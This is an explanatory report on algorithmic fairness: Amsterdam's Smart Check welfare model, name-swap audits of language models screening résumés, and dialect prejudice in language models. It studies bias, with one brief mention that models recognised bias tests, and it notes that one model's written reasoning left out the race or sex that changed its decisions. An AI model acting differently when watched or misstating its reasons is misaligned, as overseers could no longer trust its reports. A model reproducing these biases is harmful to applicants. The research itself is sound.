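The city first ran Smart Check on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors for comparison, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system.

| | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
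|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First version, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals, by 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as likely as those with a Western one | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted version, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

The city reweighted the data to correct only the difference between people with Western and non-Western nationalities. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more to those whose cases had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at. Paul de Koning, the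 consultant who managed the pilot, said of the result, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The city stated on the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. The page, last edited in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still gives these as its advantages.

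In the pilot, which ran for several months in 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city investigated more people, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The gaps by nationality and sex both reversed.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the same pilot differently. It reports that the final evaluation found the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The two accounts plainly disagree about the model's performance. They are easier to reconcile on bias, because 1,600 applications is a small number for this purpose. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, a gap of about 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that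 large about 15% of the time. If wrongful flags were three times as common, the same relative gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A difference of 22% is therefore worth worrying about, but without the underlying counts it doesn't prove that the model was biased against women.

### Why the correction did not carry over

The excess of investigations is fairly easy to explain. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applications, where problems were much rarer. If half the training cases merit investigation but only 7% of ordinary applications do, then by Bayes' rule an ordinary applicant who scores 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of meriting it. This assumes that good and bad applications each look the same in both sets of data. Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city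 could easily have raised it.

The change in base rates can also undo a fairness correction. If reweighting had lowered the non-Dutch figure on the city's measure to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, the base rates in the earlier table would imply false positive rates of about 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. In a population where 93% of applications in each group are fine, a model with those same rates would wrongly flag 24% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch applicants. The two groups would no longer be equal on the city's measure, even though the model had not changed.

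That effect would have harmed migrants, but the pilot model was biased against Dutch nationals. Overcorrection may be the better explanation. The weights cancelled out a difference between nationalities among people whom caseworkers had already selected as suspicious. If the difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and make the model more likely to flag Dutch nationals. But this doesn't explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, since the city had made no correction for sex. The mix of applicants may have changed, or chance may have played a part. Lighthouse, which had the most data, did not find a clear cause.

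Ordinary testing often misses this kind of failure. Kamiran and Calders tested their corrected models on unmodified data held out of training, but such data usually come from the same source as the training data and share its peculiarities. A team that revises a model until it passes a particular test also risks fitting the correction to chance features of that test. Amsterdam's test on a year of recent applications was more realistic than most, but the live results still differed.

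The results also depend on staff judgments about which flags were wrong. If investigators found fault more readily with migrants' paperwork, they would have recorded some wrongful flags of migrants as correct, and Dutch applicants would appear to receive a larger share of the wrongful flags than they did. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it could have affected the results for both caseworkers and the model, much as policing may have distorted the figures for COMPAS.

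### The caseworkers and the decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. It could continue only if the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and the city couldn't. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

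Investigations continued after the city stopped the model. Caseworkers went back to screening every application, though the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

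It is hard to say whether the caseworkers or the pilot version of the model were fairer. Both erred against Dutch nationals and women, but they screened different applicants in different years. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare them on the same applications. In the Pulitzer Center's version, however, a human reviewed each application at the same time. The caseworkers would also have failed if the city had demanded certainty that they didn't discriminate. One could still argue that the burden of proof should fall on the new system, since it costs money and its errors would follow a single rule applied to everyone.

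### Whether the system should have existed at all

In March 2022, before the bias results were available, the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find them. The concern has some basis, because when fraud is rare, most of a model's flags can be wrong. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them while flagging a tenth of the other 970, it flags 97 honest people, and four flags in five are wrong. But the city was also looking for honest mistakes, so it had more to find than the 3% that were fraudulent.

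Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, called the system "fundamentally a bad idea", no matter how carefully officials tested it. He argued that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, that fixing this might leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off, and so on, with each bias harder to detect than the last. He also objected to a city judging what people will do from data on past behaviour. In November 2023 he formally advised that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk.

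A Dutch court had already stopped one welfare system on privacy grounds, which equal error rates would not have addressed. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI, an automated fraud detection system, did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

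The officials replied that the city has to check applications somehow. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home. Bodaar wanted to check only those who needed it, and a more accurate model would have spared some people an investigation. Applicants would still have faced suspicion without the model, but the Participation Council's members already knew the existing process well. When told that it was biased too, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, replied that they had always said so. De Koning thought the council would never have accepted Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. That may be true, but it doesn't address the objection about proportionality.

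Similar distrust to the council's exists outside Amsterdam. Researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would rather wait longer for a human decision on benefits or get a faster one from AI, with more wrongful refusals. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that benefit recipients were more opposed to the AI than other people. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right to appeal to a human made little difference.

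Some scholars think work on statistical fairness is too narrow to account for objections like these. Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued in 2019 that this work concentrates on bad actors, one kind of disadvantage at a time and a limited set of goods. Her criticism fits Amsterdam quite well, because the city corrected for nationality but missed the growing gap for parents. It counted wrongful investigations, but van der Vliet and other advocates complained of benefits that lagged behind prices, endless paperwork and officials who distrusted them.

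Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach "formal" algorithmic fairness because it examines a single decision in isolation from the conditions around it. His "substantive" alternative is to reduce both the inequalities that feed into the decision and the harm it does when it goes against someone. A welfare office might simplify its rules so that fewer people make mistakes, and telephone about an error instead of opening an investigation. These changes seem to make errors less harmful rather than provide an escape from the conflict between fairness measures, as Green claims. As long as a city checks some applications and not others, the errors will fall unevenly by one measure or another, but an unnecessary telephone call is much easier to bear than an unannounced home visit.

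Green also cites scholars who argue that algorithms certified as fair can exacerbate oppression and legitimize unjust institutions. De Koning's remark about being able to continue is a small example of how that can happen, since a good result on one measure let the project continue despite the objections of the people it would affect. But the same kind of measurement also ended Smart Check, when the pilot's bias figures did what the Participation Council's letter had not. Critics can fairly say that if those figures had been better, the city would probably have kept the system without ever answering the council.

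In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts partly agreed with Amnesty International that the Dutch government has handled such systems so badly that it might do better to stop using them. She thinks they could work in some cases, but doubts that doing them properly is worth the expense, and suggests that governments might do more good by preventing fraud in the first place.

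Bodaar now says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. De Zwart has proposed using the technology instead to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Such a model could be just as inaccurate and uneven between groups, but the people it wrongly picked out would receive an offer of help they didn't need.

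## Résumé screening by language models: what name-swap experiments find

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own past investigations, and Amazon had earlier trained hiring software on its past job applications. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that Amazon's engineers began building software in 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars. They made 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

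By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. The engineers made the software neutral to those terms but could not guarantee that the models would not disadvantage women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the software often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

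An employer no longer needs to train its own model to screen résumés. It can give a résumé and a job advert to a general-purpose language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text, and ask whether to interview the applicant. Nobody can read through such a model's inputs for a suspicious word, so researchers mostly test it from outside, by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the answer changes.

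### What a name can and cannot signal

Economists developed this name-swap experiment to test employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

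If two applications differ only in the name, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the name. It need not come from race alone, because names also convey education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. A model also may not read a name as the researchers intend. Keita and colleagues gave four models full applications that signalled race through a name and a list of affiliations, and asked them to identify the applicant's group. The models correctly identified nearly all the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab applicants but only 8% of the white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A comparison of Black and white applicants may therefore partly be a comparison of applicants whose group the model can identify with applicants whose group it can't.

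As in the tests of medical advice, swapping names does not detect bias that depends on other details in the record. Amazon's software might have passed a name-swap test, because any mention of the women's chess club would have appeared in both versions of a résumé.

### The reversal between older and newer models

The most widely reported result for language models comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested three models that convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reported that the models preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons the researchers ran, and those with women's names in 11%. These percentages do not show what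 share of the selected candidates were white or how large the advantage was. Wilson and Caliskan also found that the length of a résumé and how common a name is in ordinary text affected the selection, so part of the effect may come from how often each name appeared in the models' training data.

Gao and colleagues instead tested models that answer questions. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,007 real American adverts for entry-level jobs, which left 24,024 pairs after a few exclusions. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They gave each of 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview. In a further experiment, they compared men's names with women's on 13 of the models.

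| Model | Released | Said yes | Racial gap (percentage points) | Gap by sex (percentage points) | Pairs in which the Black and white candidates got different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for white | 1.92 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | none clear | 5.80 for women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black | 1.85 for women | 3.8% |
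| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black | 0.84 for women | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | none clear | 0.68 for women | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black | 2.12 for women | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | none clear | none clear | 7.4% |

(The table shows seven of the 14 models. The "Said yes" column and the last column come from the experiment on race.)

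GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white candidates and the only one that favoured men. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. In the experiment on sex, ten of the 12 newer models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within individual companies. That comparison makes GPT-3.5 look worse than it was, because it approved 91% of candidates while human employers reply to few. A gap of two points is small relative to 91%, whereas the 3.2-point gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment meant that Black candidates received about a third fewer callbacks.

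Most of the gaps are also small by the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's suggests disparate impact. The ratio is about 93% for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women. If its 25% selection rate is the average for both sexes, it selected about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio just below 80%.

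An average gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs. It favored the white candidate in 1,382 of these and the Black candidate in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancelled out, but the model was still unreliable for individual candidates. The experiment included no pairs with two white names or two Black names, so it cannot show how many of these changes were due to race rather than to particular names or randomness in the model's answers.

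### What could have caused the reversal

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast collection of human writing (pre-training), then use selected examples and feedback to train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably (post-training). Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced the preference for white candidates in the text they learned from, that later post-training pushed models too far the other way, and that developers have since corrected the excess. They did not test this explanation. Only one of their 14 models dates from 2023, and the evidence for the recent correction comes largely from a single sequence of OpenAI models.

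Better evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which compared ten models before and after post-training. The researchers generated résumés for 177 occupations, stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright, and had each model choose between two candidates 70,800 times. Because the candidates' qualifications also varied, they could estimate how much weight each model gave to education, experience and skills as well as to sex and race.

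In the study, post-training increased women's advantage over equally qualified men from about 3% to 13%, and Black candidates' advantage over white ones from about 2% to 10%. An advantage of 13% means that a woman would win about 53 of 100 contests with an equally qualified man. The disadvantage for disabled candidates more than doubled, so post-training did not help every group that employers have treated badly.

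This is good evidence that post-training causes the preferences, but it does not show which part is responsible. Before post-training, the models' choices depended on hardly anything in the résumés. Post-training also made them respond three to five times as strongly to qualifications, so the effects of race and sex may have grown partly because the models started using the résumés at all. Wang and colleagues also examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. Fewer of these examples argued for equal treatment of disabled people than of women or racial minorities. That fits the idea that training on such examples makes a model favour the groups they mention, but nobody tested this by retraining the model without them.

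*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés. Language models may therefore not have simply switched from favouring men to favouring women over time.

### How the test changes the result

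In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but placed some of them lower when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They used 12 invented profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 different names, covering both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from one to five, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four.

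In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models accepted 56% of candidates. The gap between Black and white candidates was 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a gap much larger than half a point. Seven of the newer models in Gao's study had larger racial gaps than that. Qwen3.5-397B, the one model in both studies, favoured Black candidates by 1.04 points in Gao's experiment, but its ratings showed no clear difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's much smaller one.

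Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more than race or sex, but an auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily have mistaken the effect of order for an effect of race.

Models may also rate candidates differently when a request looks like a test for bias. When the four profiles in a set were identical apart from names that signalled different races, the models tied them every time. Asked later what the request had been for, they described 89% of such sets as tests of fairness or bias. But they also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may just reflect identical qualifications. The researchers then mixed strong and weak profiles, with each group's names appearing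 equally often on both. The models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests.

When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, one version seemed to make the models rate Black candidates 0.32 points lower than white ones. The cause was a scheduling error that had put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

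The results also depend on what the model is asked to produce. Gerszberg and colleagues found that their models were more likely to hire women, but most offered women less money. Averaged across industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Keita and colleagues asked five models, most of them old or small, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

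The male and female versions of those résumés differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions on 300 résumés. The words associated with men raised the salary in every case. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the researchers told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they described it as a senior expert trained in fairness.

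This helps explain why GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao's experiment but gave men $899 more in Keita's. When the descriptions were held fixed, using a man's name, title and pronouns did not raise the model's salary estimates. The pay gap seems to have come from differences between the descriptions, which a name-swap experiment removes.

The wording of the job advert can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate from one to ten how well a job suited a candidate. Women scored 6.7 for adverts that used words such as "competitive" and 7.5 for adverts that used words such as "supportive", while men's scores changed much less. For race, the researchers compared adverts that welcomed under-represented candidates with adverts for the same jobs that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and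 a polished style.

| | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Black | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Hispanic | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Asian | 8.3 | 6.7 |

The "cultural fit" wording mainly removed a large advantage that the inclusive wording had given candidates who were not white. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty on those candidates, and Black candidates did lose the most points, but no group scored below white candidates under either advert. The advantage may also have been partly justified, because the models were judging how well the job suited the person, and an advert that welcomes minorities could be a better match for them. The researchers stated each candidate's race outright and wrote the adverts to be extreme, so ordinary adverts would probably have weaker effects.

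### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, the instructions brought the gaps close to zero. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Even with the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

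These gaps are far larger than those in Gao's study and were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by six to nine points when Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Meta's description of itself praises diversity, which might have explained the preference, but the gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases.

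Gerszberg and colleagues also found that neither asking models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity and fairness reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Reading a model's stated reasons does not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases.

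### Hiding names

Removing names from résumés is an attempt to meet the bias-free requirement by hiding race and gender from the model, but it fails because other details carry the same information. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. This preference largely disappeared when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, which suggests that it was about race rather than the universities' prestige.

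Employers could also remove universities, clubs and revealing adjectives, but they use these details to judge candidates. Removing names at least prevents discrimination by name, provided that the employer does it for everyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models gave résumés lower scores when they included any name, while others gave them higher scores. An employer that removed names from only some applications could therefore create a new unfairness between applicants.

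### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model while it runs. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. Each time the model processed a résumé, they moved the résumé's position along both directions to the midpoint between the groups. If Black candidates averaged 4 on the race direction and white candidates averaged 10, every résumé would get a 7.

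In the four open models the researchers tested, this reduced every gap to less than 2.5 percentage points, and most to less than one. It worked on real résumés even though they had found the directions using invented scenarios. By contrast, an earlier attempt by others had cut bias by only about half and had not carried over well to new prompts. Most models lost little general ability, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

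Editing a model's internal numbers is the most promising of the remedies for language models, but employers that rent a model over the internet usually cannot do this themselves and would depend on the supplier. The researchers tested only two races and two sexes, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The edit can stop a model from using a candidate's race, but, like removing race from the model's inputs, it cannot correct a hiring standard that itself disadvantages one group, as Duke Power's diploma rule did.

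### Leaving the decision to a person

In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they did not reject anyone without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Researchers there had 528 people choose between candidates of different races with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which were biased. Participants mostly went along with the bias unless it was obvious. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that they followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Human review therefore seems a weak protection against the gaps found in name-swap experiments, most of which are too small to notice from a handful of candidates.

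### What one audit of one model establishes

Gao's result indicates that when GPT-5.4-mini screened short profiles for entry-level American jobs, one at a time and without reasoning first, it said yes to Black and white names at rates that differed by less than about half a percentage point. This does not show that the model is unbiased, or that it would treat candidates equally if an employer added a page about its culture or asked it to rank candidates or suggest a salary.

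Name-swap results also may not hold for other signals of a person's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names with other signals, including explicit statements and dialect. A test that used only one kind of signal would have got the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. Names were among the more consistent signals, and most of the disagreement came from dialect and users' earlier conversations.

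Wilson and Caliskan's 85% figure is good evidence about three models that rank documents by similarity, but weak evidence about a chatbot released two years later. Someone who cites it to show that AI hiring tools favour white men, or cites Gao's study to show that they favour Black women, makes a claim about products that neither study tested. This matters for the bias audits that New York City requires and for the lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, because both concern particular products in use.

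An employer that wants to know whether its own system is biased has to test it with its own adverts, instructions and kinds of résumé, and in the answer format it uses. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats, checking that each group's names appear on equally strong applications, and planting a known bias to see whether the test detects it. Their own test reliably detected planted gaps of a quarter of a rank or more, but not the smallest ones. The employer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. OpenAI has already retired GPT-3.5, the one model in Gao's study that favoured white candidates and men.

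## Dialect prejudice in language models trained to avoid racism

A language model can pick up someone's race from their dialect as well as their name. Many Black Americans speak or write African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" marks something that happens regularly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by this dialect when nobody mentions race.

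### The matched texts

Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners what they think of the speakers. Hofmann's team did the same with text. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English, and a second set of tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. For the paired tweets, the score for an adjective is

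average of log [P(adjective after the African American English tweet) / P(adjective after its Standard American English translation)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first tweet and 1% after the second, the ratio is two and its logarithm is positive. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from the Princeton studies, which have asked Americans since 1933 to pick words that describe ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect. They were also among the five that participants most often chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in humans.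 That comparison is uneven, because the Princeton participants knew they were giving their opinion of a race and may have softened it, while the models were tested indirectly.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and singer. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the researchers said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. Because the researchers adjusted for how readily each model produced words such as "convicted"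 without a tweet, the rates are useful mainly for comparing the dialects, not for estimating how often a model would convict anyone.

### What human feedback changed

Of the five models, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback. When the researchers explicitly mentioned Black people, the adjectives these two models associated most strongly with them were all positive, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives the models associated most strongly with speakers of the dialect were all negative.

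The most direct evidence about the effect of training with human feedback comes from comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which was trained without it. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for Black people, with race stated | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

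Only the first change is statistically significant. Human feedback therefore seems to have widened the gap between the model's open associations with Black people and its associations with their dialect by improving the open ones. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained on feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 doesn't establish that, since chance could easily explain the difference. Their evidence about model size is better. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less open prejudice, but more covert prejudice against its speakers.

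### Why the training signal missed it

Human feedback usually comes from people who compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. A rater will reject an answer that calls Black people lazy, but an answer that suggests a job as a cook to someone who wrote in dialect looks harmless. To notice a problem, the rater would have to see what the model suggests when the same person writes in Standard American English, which the usual comparison does not include.

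Hofmann and colleagues give a similar explanation. People know to look for openly racist text, so developers filter it out and train models not to produce it. But common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

Reward models may even reinforce this prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on African American English, often scored it below mainstream white English, and steered conversations towards the latter even when the prompt was in African American English.

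If the missing comparison causes the bias, adding it to training should reduce the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained a small Llama model to give each dialect tweet the same ratings it had given the standard version. The gaps between the two versions' ratings shrank for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but did not shrink consistently when it rated both together. The explanation therefore seems correct but incomplete, and the remedy is only partial.

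### Models that pass explicit tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people reveal when asked directly about a group, from implicit bias, which appears only in indirect tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction to eight models. GPT-4 did well on direct tests. When a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

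The indirect test gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two labels beside each. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, such as "tragic". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations matching 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also reports little explicit but significant implicit stereotyping in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

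Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3, whose developer publishes versions from before and after post-training. Post-training cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of stereotyped word pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. They found that a smaller post-trained version mostly represented "black" and "white" in the word test as colours, and suggest that the safeguards work only when the model represents the subject as race. When they replaced the model's internal numbers for the two words with those from a phrase about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in résumé screening by doing the reverse, removing the model's signal for race.

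Sun's result also casts doubt on the word test. If a model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "tragic" may reflect the symbolism of darkness and be weak evidence of how the model treats Black people. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased level. Bai and colleagues likewise found a weaker effect for African names than for the word "black". The test therefore probably overstates racial bias when it uses colour words. This objection doesn't apply to Bai and colleagues' results on gender, which used names such as Ben and Julia, or to the dialect experiment.

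Letting a model reason before it answers reduces these associations in some cases. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai's test on 15 stereotypes. Scores range from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

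### Dialect tests on newer models

The dialect effect persists in recent models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts (15 personal introductions and 20 messages) in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

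| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English (percentage points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

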